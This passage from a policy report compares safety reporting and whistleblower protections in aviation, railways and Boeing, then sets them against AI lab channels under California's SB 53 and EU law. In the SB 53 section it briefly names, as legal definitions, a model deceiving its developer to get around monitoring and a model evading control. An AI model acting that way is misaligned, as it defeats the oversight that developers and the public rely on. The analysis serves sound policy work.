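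MARPA, an association of companies that make replacement parts, complained that it was unclear what the FAA should do with the summaries, if anything. This is a fair criticism. The FAA replied that Congress required it to collect them, but that doesn't explain how it would use them. Other commenters asked why the duty did not apply to everyone or to no one. The agency explained that only manufacturers subject to the duty are protected from public disclosure, so summaries from an airline could become public.

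### The Aviation Safety Action Program

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) gives employees and the regulator a role in the reporting process. It began as a trial, and the FAA published its first guidance on the program in January 1997, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. An airline, repair shop or other eligible company signs an agreement with the FAA and with the union, if there is one. Joining is voluntary, and any party can withdraw at any time for any reason, but the parties must finish handling the reports they already have.

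An event review committee considers the reports. It has one member from management, one from the employee group or its union, and one FAA inspector. FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the current guidance, requires the committee to reach consensus on whether to accept each report and what corrective action to recommend. Consensus means that all the members voluntarily agree to a decision that each finds acceptable, even if some don't think it is the best one available.

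For example, the FAA member might want a mechanic to repeat a full training course, while the union member thinks a conversation is enough. They might settle on an hour of supervised practice. Senior managers at the airline, the union and the FAA are not supposed to overrule their representatives, because representatives who need permission for every compromise cannot really negotiate.

If the members disagree about accepting a report of an apparent violation, the FAA member decides. This leaves the regulator with significant power, because acceptance protects the reporter from FAA enforcement action, with some exceptions.

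The committee has less power over the company. It sends recommendations about the airline's procedures to the head of the department concerned, and the company may adopt, modify or decline them. If the company declines, the programme manager must record the reason in the database. Under ASAP that can be any reason, whereas OSHA's clarifications on hazard analysis limit an employer to four documented grounds for rejecting a team's recommendation. A union that can block a decision about one mechanic's retraining can therefore only advise on the faulty instructions that misled the mechanic.

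Still, the inspector sits on the committee and can learn of a recommendation the company turned down. The FAA has the same legal powers over an airline that runs only an internal system, and can ask it for information showing that the system meets the rules. But no inspector helps decide what to do about each report.

An ASAP satisfies the duty to have a confidential reporting system, but only for the employees it covers. An airline with a programme only for its pilots needs another arrangement for its mechanics and ramp workers. In January 2026, FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) to Support Corporate Safety Management* introduced a version in which one agreement can cover all of a corporation's employees. Contractors' employees can take part if their employer's contract binds them to the programme's terms, so an airline can include mechanics at outside repair shops.

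The programme gives the FAA many reports it would probably not otherwise see. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), which helps business and charter operators run such programmes, submitted 760 reports about 432 events between January and June 2026. Of the reports, 703 (about 93 per cent) were "sole-source", meaning that all the available evidence of the event came from ASAP reports. The figures cover one part of the industry and do not show how serious the events were.

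### NASA's reporting system

The Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from anyone in aviation, including people whose employers have no programme of their own. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA, which cannot fine an airline or suspend a pilot's licence, runs it and receives the reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as saying it recognised that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting a system it ran itself.

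A safety analyst reads each report and removes anything that could identify the person who sent it, but keeps the details of the incident. NASA can then send an alert to an organisation with the authority to act, publish extracts in a monthly newsletter, or add the report to a public database. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts since 1976.

The NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System reported in April 2026 that it generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and had received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, the latest month for which it gave a breakdown, it received 8,846:

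| Reporter | Reports in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Airline and air taxi pilots | 4,695 |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 1,418 |
| Flight attendants | 1,302 |
| Military and other | 672 |
| Air traffic controllers | 266 |
| Mechanics | 260 |
| Dispatchers | 233 |

Pilots wrote about 69 per cent of these reports and mechanics only 3 per cent. The difference does not show that mechanics make fewer mistakes, because a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude usually knows it within minutes and has a licence to protect, whereas a mechanic may never find out that a bolt was loose.

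The totals are also a poor measure of how safe flying is. Several people may report the same event, as the charter figures show, and the total may rise because more things are going wrong or because people have become more willing to report them. The reports are better evidence that a particular problem exists than of how common it is.

NASA issued 36 alerts in the same month, or about one for every 250 reports it received. Many reports describe a lapse the writer already understands, so most would not need an alert. But a person who reports a specific problem to NASA has little reason to expect that the report will get it fixed. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and leaves the proper authorities to investigate and decide whether to act.

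The system's strength is that its warnings reach beyond a single company. In 1974, United Airlines warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. An internal company system could fail in the same way today. Part 5 now somewhat reduces that risk by requiring a company that identifies a hazard to notify others that contribute to the safety of its services and could address the problem. That would include a supplier or a repair shop, but not necessarily a competitor that uses the same airport.

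### Compulsory reports and deadlines in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* requires pilots in command, air traffic staff, ground handlers and people who design, build or maintain aircraft to report certain occurrences that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. These occurrences include near collisions, structural defects and maintenance problems. Each company must also run a voluntary reporting system for other hazards and for people who have no duty to report.

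The main deadlines are:

- 72 hours for the individual to report, from the time they become aware of the occurrence
- another 72 hours for the company to pass the details to the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency, once it becomes aware itself
- 30 days from the individual's report for the company to send its preliminary analysis and any planned action, if it has identified an actual or potential safety risk
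- three months from the individual's report, "in principle", for the final results

The 72-hour limits apply to compulsory reports. A company must pass on a voluntary report "in a timely manner" if it may involve a safety risk, and the later deadlines for analysis then apply to that report too.

These deadlines prevent a company from quietly leaving a serious report in a queue. California's refinery rule gives the company 30 days to reply to the worker in writing. The European deadlines instead require the company to report its findings to the authority, which can make the company do more if the response is inadequate. A regulator can judge the analysis better than most workers, but the person who raised the problem may be left out.

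The regulation is more precise than part 5 about names. Each company must designate one or more people to handle reports independently. Other staff may learn personal details only when "absolutely necessary" to investigate an occurrence, and the national database may never contain them.

It also requires every company to adopt internal rules on just culture, the principle that employers do not punish honest mistakes reported in good faith but do not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. The company must consult its staff representatives before adopting the rules, and a national body may ask to review them before they take effect. Employees can report breaches to that body.

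This is a participation duty, but a narrow one. Representatives can influence how the company distinguishes a mistake from gross negligence, which may determine whether anyone uses the system. The duty does not cover what the company does about reported hazards.

### The international standard

Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation underlies both the American and the European rules. It is the safety management standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, and covers how states oversee safety, what companies' safety management systems should include, and how to collect, analyse, exchange and protect safety information.

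The third edition of Annex 19 appeared in November 2025, according to Dandy Booksellers' *Annex 19* listing. It follows an amendment that ICAO's Council adopted on 23 June 2025. According to ICAO's *Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2026), the amendment took effect on 4 November 2025 and applies from 26 November 2026. The amended annex has a chapter on developing "safety intelligence", roughly what analysts can learn by processing safety data.

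Annex 19 is addressed to states, so an employee cannot use it directly against an airline. The FAA said in 2024 that each country implements the annex through its own legal system, and that part 5 contained all the elements of the annex's framework. The FAA was referring to the edition then in force, and would have to check part 5 against the new edition before saying so again.

### Confidential and anonymous reports

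The National Business Aviation Association told the FAA that some companies might prefer anonymous reporting because it would make employees more comfortable. The FAA decided that an anonymous system could meet the requirement if the company ran it properly, but declined to make anonymity compulsory. Another FAA rule does require companies that manage aircraft for several part-owners to have an "internal anonymous safety reporting procedure", according to Angle of Attack's *Internal Safety Reporting and Incident/accident Response*.

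Someone who reports anonymously does not have to trust anyone to keep their name secret, because the company never has it. This advantage matters most to people who think the recipients are part of the problem, such as a mechanic whose complaint is about the head of safety.

When a report is anonymous, investigators can't ask the person who wrote it to clarify a vague note or tell them what came of it, unless the system lets people exchange messages under a code number. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) could hardly work with anonymous reports, because its committee has to know who made a mistake before it can arrange retraining.

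Confidential reports allow these exchanges, but the reporter has to trust the people who know their name to keep it secret. Removing the name may not hide the reporter's identity, since a supervisor can often guess who wrote a report from a small team. The same would be true at an AI lab where three people ran a particular test.

EU law reflects this difficulty by distinguishing two ways of editing a report. "Disidentified" information leaves out personal data such as names and addresses. "Anonymisation" also removes details from which a reader could infer who was involved, including the name of the company. Removing more detail protects the reporter better but leaves less for other people to learn from.

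NASA gets some of the benefits of both named and anonymous reporting. Each report arrives with the author's name, so NASA can clear up anything uncertain before it removes the author's identity and makes the report public. After that, nobody can go back to the author with another question. This suits a system that publishes lessons, but it would suit an airline less well, because an airline may need a mechanic's help for weeks while it looks for the cause of a problem.

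Confidential reporting seems the better default for most hazards, with an anonymous route for people who would otherwise say nothing. The FAA's position allows a company to offer both, but it also seems to allow only the anonymous route, which would make reports harder to investigate and easier to ignore.

### One report from filing to feedback

Suppose a mechanic at a US airline with an ASAP finds during a routine check that the bolts on a fuel pump are too loose. The airline's job card gives a lower tightening torque than the maintenance manual requires. The mechanic realises they used the same card on two other aircraft last week.

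The first step is to correct the bolts and tell the maintenance department about the other two aircraft, which would otherwise fly with loose fuel pumps. A confidential report is too slow for this because the committee may not meet for days. The warning is needed even though it could weaken the mechanic's protection, since the airline would then know about the mistake from a source other than the report.

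The mechanic then files a report describing the loose bolts, the card and the earlier jobs. The programme manager records it and sends it to the committee, without the mechanic's name if the programme withholds names. Because the report involves an apparent breach of the regulations, the FAA member has to take part.

The committee first decides whether to accept the report. It probably will, because the mechanic used the wrong value given on the company's card, which looks like an honest mistake. If a second mechanic tightened the bolts, the committee may invite that person to report too. If they ignore the invitation, they could face an FAA investigation, so reporting a mistake can have consequences for a colleague.

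The members may interview the mechanic and compare the card with the manual. Suppose they find that someone copied the value from the instructions for an older pump. They might ask the mechanic to review how to check a card against the manual, and the airline should keep any record of this out of the mechanic's training and personnel files. They would also recommend that the airline correct the card, inspect every aircraft on which mechanics had used it, and look for the same error on other cards.

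The head of maintenance might correct the card and inspect the aircraft but refuse to check the other cards because of the cost. The programme manager would record that reason. The airline would still have its duties under part 5, so it should assess the risk that other cards are wrong and later check whether its corrections worked. The committee also reviews its database every year, partly to see whether a later change, such as a new edition of the manual, has undone an earlier correction.

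The mechanic can ask the programme manager about progress while the case is open, and receives individual feedback on the outcome once the committee closes it. The airline also publishes summaries of reports and trends for other staff. The FAA considers visible results important for keeping employees' trust, and someone who never hears back has little reason to report again.

The mechanic can also send a report to NASA. According to NASA, some companies electronically transfer reports they have already collected, so the mechanic may not have to write it twice. If other airlines use the same pump, a NASA alert or newsletter item could prompt them to check their own job cards. NASA would not determine whether the card was wrong or order anyone to correct it.

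In Europe a mechanic would probably have to report the same discovery, since loose bolts on a fuel pump may pose a significant risk. A mechanic who found them on the morning of 1 March would have until the morning of 4 March. If the mechanic used all of that time, the airline would have until 7 March to notify the authority, until 3 April to send its preliminary analysis and, in principle, until 4 June to send the final one.

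The airline would have to carry out the corrections it had judged appropriate and check that they worked. It would also have to inform its employees and contractors regularly about occurrences that had led to action. Under the regulation, the mechanic would not be entitled to a personal reply, and the airline would not have to explain a decision that no action was necessary.

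## Protection for people who report, and what happens when they doubt it

The mechanic who reports loose bolts on a fuel pump also admits to having used the wrong torque on two other aircraft. Few people would admit that in writing if they expected to lose their job or licence for it. Just culture is meant to remove that fear without excusing every kind of misconduct.

### What just culture protects

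The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 defines just culture as one that does not punish people for acts, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training". The definition excludes gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Because it takes experience and training into account, an apprentice and an inspector with twenty years' experience could deserve different treatment for the same mistake.

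Article 16 of the regulation turns this into a rule for employers, who may not penalise employees or contract staff on the basis of an occurrence report. Traficom's *Just culture*, guidance from the Finnish transport regulator, explains that this covers the people a report mentions as well as the person who wrote it. They lose the protection in two situations:

- wilful misconduct
- a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk, together with a profound failure to take the care that the situation evidently required, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises aviation safety

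Ordinary carelessness does not meet the second test, even if the result is bad.

Under Article 16, member states must also not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches that they learn of only through a report, but national criminal law takes precedence. A just culture declaration published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) applies only inside organisations and does not override national courts. A mechanic could therefore keep their job after a fatal mistake and still be prosecuted.

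In the US, the exceptions depend on where the report goes. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) excludes apparent criminal activity, substance abuse, intentional falsification, and events that appear to involve an intentional disregard for safety.

If a person reports their own breach of a rule to NASA, the FAA can waive the penalty but still find that they broke the rule. To qualify, the breach must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have sent the report within ten days and have no FAA violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not bind the employer. In an airline's internal reporting system, company policy defines which behaviour the airline will punish.

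Terms such as "gross negligence" leave a lot to judgement. *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), a thesis from Lund University, concluded that it was unrealistic to expect a single European understanding of where acceptable behaviour ends. When the European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years, it also reported difficulties in implementing the just culture provisions.

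### Three cases at the boundary

Suppose a mechanic misreads 54 as 45 on a job card, sets the wrench too low and reports the mistake the next day. All of these systems would normally protect the mechanic, because the mistake was honest. If the part fails and causes an accident, the mechanic loses NASA's waiver but not necessarily the protection of Article 16, so the American waiver depends partly on luck.

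A knowing shortcut is harder to classify. Suppose the mechanic skips a second torque check because the aircraft is late, a supervisor is waiting and everyone on the shift skips it too. The mechanic broke the rule on purpose, so NASA's waiver would not apply. An ASAP committee would have to decide whether the mechanic had disregarded safety or had believed, even if wrongly, that the first check was enough. In Europe, the employer could call it wilful misconduct, while the mechanic's representative could argue the company had tolerated the practice for years.

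If the mechanic also signed a form saying the second check was done, the US programme would probably treat this as falsification and reject the report. That is understandable because airlines rely on those signatures. But the airline also needs to know that its schedule is leading people to sign for work they haven't done, and the people who could tell it have the most to lose by reporting.

In the last case, the report is true but breaks a confidentiality rule. A mechanic notices that a supplier's confidential drawing specifies a bracket that is too thin, and attaches the drawing to a report. If the report goes to company staff who are entitled to see the drawing, there is probably no breach. If the mechanic gives the drawing to a journalist, just culture offers little help, because it concerns mistakes in the work, not deliberate disclosure of a document. If the mechanic sends it to the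 FAA, federal law protects the complaint, but the airline may argue that it is punishing only the release of the drawing. The same problem can arise at an AI lab, where the evidence of a hazard may be confidential.

### How anti-retaliation law differs

Just culture mainly protects people from the consequences of their own mistakes, whereas anti-retaliation law protects them from punishment for complaining, usually about something their employer or a colleague has done. Two US statutes show the difference.

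| | Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act | Aviation whistleblower statute, 49 U.S.C. 42121 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Workplace safety and health | Actual or alleged violations of federal aviation safety rules |
| Deadline for complaining to OSHA | 30 days after the retaliation | 90 days after the retaliation |
| What the employee must show | The employer would not have acted but for the complaint | The complaint contributed to the employer's action |
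| Next step | Only the Department of Labor can sue, in federal court | Either side can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge |
| Remedies | Reinstatement, back pay and other appropriate relief | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages and legal costs |

If a refinery sacked a pump operator on 1 March for writing to OSHA about leaking seals, the operator would have until 31 March to file a retaliation complaint. An airline mechanic sacked on the same day for reporting a safety problem would have until 30 May. The mechanic's case would also be easier to win, because once the mechanic shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the airline must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the mechanic anyway. OSHA can order the airline to take the mechanic back while the case continues.

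Neither statute would necessarily protect the mechanic who reported the loose bolts. The airline could not lawfully suspend the mechanic for the report, but it could argue that it suspends everyone who uses the wrong torque. Just culture addresses this by protecting people from punishment for the honest mistakes they report. The aviation statute also does not protect employees who deliberately cause a safety violation, unless their employer told them to.

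A mechanic who reports a manager for ordering false inspections has made no mistake, so leniency does not help. The danger is retaliation by a powerful person, and a legal remedy may come only after months without pay. Confidentiality helps earlier, because a manager who does not know who complained cannot easily retaliate.

### The railway experiment

Evidence that confidential reporting prevents accidents is scarce. Aviation's programmes cover so much of the industry that few comparable airlines lack one. The closest thing to a controlled test is probably the Confidential Close Call Reporting System on US railways.

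Much of the system comes from aviation. A worker reports a close call to an outside body, now NASA. NASA removes the worker's name and sends the report to a team from the railway, its unions and the rail regulator (the Federal Railroad Administration). The team looks for causes and recommends corrections. Workers who report are protected from discipline for the events their railway's agreement covers.

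The Federal Railroad Administration's *Risk Mitigation Success Stories* (2024) describes a team that received many reports of drivers breaking a 10 mph limit on track built for 30 mph. The team asked why the limit existed, found that the railway had installed the circuits at a level crossing incorrectly ten years earlier, and worked with the engineering department to correct them. If the railway had only disciplined the drivers, it might never have found the fault.

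In *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019) studied pilot programs at parts of Union Pacific, Canadian Pacific, New Jersey Transit and Amtrak. They followed each program for about five years, combining accident records with interviews and staff surveys. They numbered the sites to conceal which railway was which.

| Site | Derailments measured | Before | After | Change | Comparison site |
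|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caused by human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | Down 41% | Up 9%, not statistically significant |
| 2 | Caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | Down 30% | None |
| 3 | In the yard, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | Down 20%, not statistically significant | None |
| 4 | All causes, per year | 22 | 15 | Down 32% | Down 40% |

The evaluators concluded that the system had reduced derailments at the first three sites but not at Site 4. Derailments at Site 4 fell by more than those at Sites 2 and 3, but they were also falling elsewhere on the same railway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have misleadingly suggested that the system had worked there. The evaluators had no similar check for a wider decline at Sites 2 and 3, and Site 3 was running another safety programme at the same time.

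The case for the system therefore rests largely on Site 1, where derailments fell substantially while those at a similar site under the same senior manager did not. But Site 1's rate began at more than twice that of the comparison site, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal after a bad period. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the baseline covered three and a half years.

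There are other reasons for caution:

- The evaluators chose different measures for different sites, partly on the basis of interviews, which gave them more chances to find an improvement.
- At Site 2 they compared months of heavy and light use of the system, and most of the "light" months came before it started.
- They briefed the railways on what was working, so a railway without evaluators might do worse.
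- They could not measure the effect on speeding, the most common subject of reports. The usual measure is how many drivers lose their certification, but reporters were exempt from that penalty.

Injuries at Site 2 fell by 18 per cent during periods of heavy use, but the other sites showed no measurable effect on injuries.

The later evidence is weaker. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found that participating railways had lower accident rates than others in some cases, but not consistently over time. The comparison did not account for other differences between the railways. NASA took 30 to 90 days to process a report, and only about 50 to 60 per cent of reporters responded when it called for more detail. Of 232 corrective actions, nearly 44 per cent were administrative or organisational,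 such as new procedures or training, and under 16 per cent were engineering changes, which can cost more but rely less on people's memory.

The railway evidence makes it plausible that confidential reporting prevents some accidents, and fairly clear that it uncovers hazards managers did not know about. The evidence does not support a general estimate of how many accidents a new system would prevent.

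### Why a rise in reports can be good news

A company's incident records, like NASA's totals, can rise simply because people have become more willing to report. Suppose 100 incidents occur in a year and workers report 10 per cent of them, so the company records ten. If incidents then fall to 60 but workers report 80 per cent, the company records 48, almost five times as many, although the workplace has become safer.

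Something like this may have happened at Site 1 with run-through switches. A train runs through a switch when it passes over one set for the wrong track, which can damage the switch and derail the next train. Ranney and colleagues found that recorded incidents in the category that mainly covers these switches rose from an average of 0.3 a month to 2.8. The cost of accidents caused by human factors fell by 53 per cent in the same period. That fall was not statistically significant, and it excluded one derailment that cost more than $2 million.

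Interviews at Site 2 suggest how more reporting could reduce accidents. Crews had sometimes tried to repair damaged switches themselves to avoid punishment, and had not always done it properly. Once they could report damage without being punished, qualified staff could fix the switch before the next train arrived.

But more reports are not always a sign of trust. Site 4 had more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site, but the evaluators rated its programme the worst of the four. Many reports contained too little detail to be useful, and some workers apparently sent them mainly to escape discipline. Management had also introduced a harsher disciplinary system, and one worker lost six months of work for an offence related to his report. The share of surveyed workers willing to report fell from 82 to 62 per cent at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83 per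 cent at Sites 1 and 2. Of the unwilling workers at Site 4, 55 per cent said reporting was too much bother, 29 per cent feared punishment and 23 per cent expected nothing to change.

Companies can also doubt that a system is confidential. Site 1 had the best results but later withdrew, partly because it did not believe a national database would conceal its identity. Both freight railways in the pilot eventually left.

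In March 2023, after a derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, all the large freight railways promised to join the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). The BLET, a union of train drivers, says that most of them broke the promise and still discipline workers harshly for reporting safety violations. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined a pilot that one large freight railway did start, at three terminals. Workers there remained wary of promises of confidentiality and protection from discipline. They had some reason to wait and see, because the pilot was originally planned for only twelve months and the railway had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year. The evaluation recommends longer trials, because workers gain trust by seeing that colleagues who report are not punished and that reports lead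 to fixes.

### The airline programmes that lapsed

Even an established reporting programme can end over a dispute about discipline. In 2008 American Airlines' programme for pilots, one of the oldest in the industry, expired after the company and the pilots' union failed to agree on protection from discipline. Pilots' programmes at Delta, Comair and US Airways also lapsed in the late 2000s.

The agreements were voluntary, so the FAA could not order either side to renew them. Pilots could still report to NASA, but NASA could not bring the airline and the union together to correct a problem, and its waiver did not bind the airline. The conflict was therefore over protection that only the airline could offer.

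American and its pilots revived their programme in 2009. If such an agreement lapsed today, the FAA's 2015 rules would still require the airline to run a confidential reporting system. But the union and the FAA would lose their places on the committee, and pilots would have to trust a system run entirely by the company whose discipline they feared.

### Boeing's reporting system

Boeing already had a safety management system and several ways to report concerns when a panel examined its safety culture. Congress had ordered the review in 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, and the panel's members came from the FAA, airlines, unions and other aerospace companies. They conducted more than 250 interviews and reviewed over 4,000 pages of documents, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*. The panel published its findings on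 26 February 2024, seven weeks after the cover over an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but its task was not to investigate that accident.

AIN's *Boeing Missing Key Elements of Safety Culture* (2024) reported that Boeing employees did not know which reporting system to use or when, and that the panel could not find a "consistent and clear" channel. Most employees did not show a good understanding of just culture. Koenig (2024) reported that the employees who checked Boeing's aircraft doubted whether they could raise problems without retaliation.

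Boeing employees had a concrete reason to doubt that they were protected. Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says* explains that the managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline typically also investigated safety issues, sometimes within their own chain of command. An inspector who reported pressure to approve unfinished work might find that the person applying the pressure was responsible for investigating the report, in which case a promise of confidentiality would offer little protection.

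Boeing had encouraged its staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen". The Air Current quotes the panel as finding that seeking and listening received little or no attention. The panel also concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring whether its safety initiatives worked, because it produced no quantifiable measures of them.

The FAA told Boeing to produce a plan with milestones for every recommendation, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'*. Boeing presented a wider safety and quality plan in May 2024 and said it had strengthened Speak Up, its main internal reporting system. It also said Speak Up received over 500 per cent more reports in January and February 2024 than in the same months of 2023. The increase may well be good news, but it came too early to result from changes made in response to the panel. The door panel accident had given employees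 an obvious reason to report problems, and the number of reports does not show how many led to a correction.

In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the door panel had come off because Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. The board recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

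In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee who carried out checks on the agency's behalf had decided that a 737 MAX did not meet the standards, and that a colleague pressed the employee to approve it anyway so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. The accident and the alleged violations both predate Boeing's 2024 plan, so neither shows whether employees trust the revised system.

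## The channels AI lab employees have now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first US law to require an AI lab to give its staff a way to report that a model was dangerous. It resembles the aviation whistleblower statute more than the refinery rules on consultation, because most of its provisions on employees forbid retaliation and only one requires a company to set up a reporting channel.

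### Who may report what under SB 53

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing or addressing the risk of a "critical safety incident". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

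It is unclear how many people this covers, and a court may have to decide. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, suggests that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered. A broad reading of the definition could include everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow reading could include only the few people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

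Covered employees may report a breach of the Act's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
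- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. They may report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not prevent such reports by contract or policy.

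Employees who are not covered rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law. SB 53 reduces this limitation by requiring the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Breaking the framework is therefore illegal, and any employee may report it under the general law.

Suppose a lab promises in its framework that, before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can help with biological weapons. An engineer who maintains the computing cluster learns that the team skipped the test. The engineer may report this to the Attorney General without estimating how many people the model could kill. If the lab never promised the test, the engineer probably has nothing illegal to report, and only a covered employee could report the danger itself. The lab writes the framework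 and may change it as long as it publishes a justification, so what most employees can report depends on what their employer has promised.

### The anonymous process

A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month it must tell the person who reported how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

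The monthly update is more than US airlines have to provide, since the FAA does not require them to reply to internal reports. The quarterly reports also make it harder for directors to say later that nobody told them. But neither is fast. If a tester files a report on 1 March about a model due for release on 10 March, the first update may not arrive until the end of the month, and the directors may learn of the report even later. SB 53 does not require the company to delay the release while it investigates.

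To send monthly updates to an anonymous person, a company also needs something like the code numbers that some anonymous systems in aviation could use. Even then, LawAI expects that companies can often work out who wrote a report, especially if only covered employees may use the process, and the Act does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The burden of proof matches the aviation whistleblower statute's, so the employee only has to show that the report contributed to the company's action. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues. When deciding, it must consider the effect on other covered employees who might want to speak up.

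The state's penalty is much weaker. It comes from the older Labor Code and is capped at $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a company that has only just reached the revenue threshold, $10,000 is 0.002 per cent of a year's revenue. The main deterrent is therefore a lawsuit by the employee, who must be willing to bring one.

### Criticisms, and the case for a narrow law

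LawAI concludes that SB 53 greatly increases the number of safety problems that employees can report but only partly protects the people who report them. One of its objections is that neither SB 53 nor the general law covers contractors, whom labs often hire to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to evaluate them for dangerous capabilities. The British offshore regulations, by comparison, give contractors the same vote as the operator's staff.

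Other objections concern the threshold. If a covered employee expects a model to contribute to 40 deaths, hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or a huge cyberattack that a human directs, the risk does not count as catastrophic. The harm from a new kind of risk is also very hard to estimate, so people who are unsure whether it meets the threshold may keep quiet. LawAI notes that New York's whistleblower law covers a danger to even one person.

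SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous process in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the report is true. Someone who honestly reports a vague worry, and whose identity then leaks, may have no claim under the Act even though they used the process correctly.

It is also uncertain what the authorities would do with a report. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, has no clear power to make them change anything.

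LawAI gives part of a reasonable case for a narrow scope. The people responsible for critical safety incidents are usually the best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. A high threshold also keeps a small state office from having to sort through every complaint about a chatbot's behaviour. Labs have real secrets too, including the models themselves, and every new recipient is another place they could leak from.

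These arguments apply more strongly to reports to outsiders than to the internal process. A company loses little by letting its cluster engineer send an anonymous note to its own safety team, and the engineer may be the only person to notice that a test never ran. The mechanics at the Ciniza refinery were not responsible for assessing major hazards either, but they knew the seals kept needing replacement because they did the work.

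There are no official figures yet on how covered employees have used the law. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual summary of their reports that leaves out names and trade secrets.

### Which companies are large enough

On 26 January 2026 LawAI listed only OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is almost certainly out of date. Anthropic and Google both earn far more than $500 million a year, so they count as large frontier developers if they have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They very probably have, given how much computing power leading models now take. Anthropic also published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests that it expected the Act to apply to it.

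Only large developers have to offer the anonymous process. Labs do not always publish how much computing power went into a model, so staff at a smaller company may not know whether their employer has to offer it.

### The European Union

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It protects contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must run a confidential reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months, tell the person who made it what they have done or plan to do.

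The directive can protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities did not act in time on an earlier report, or if the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. California has no comparable protection, and LawAI criticises SB 53 for not explicitly protecting public disclosure even in an emergency.

However, the directive covers a danger only if it involves a breach of a listed EU law. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so skipping an evaluation could well be a breach. If the company ran the evaluation but interpreted the results too optimistically, that would be harder to classify as a breach.

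The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a model's developer can use it to report anonymously in any official EU language. They can also answer the office's questions through a secure inbox without giving their names, which solves the main practical problem with anonymous reports, that the recipient can't ask follow-up questions. A researcher in San Francisco could use the tool too, but it is doubtful whether the directive would help them against a dismissal under California law.

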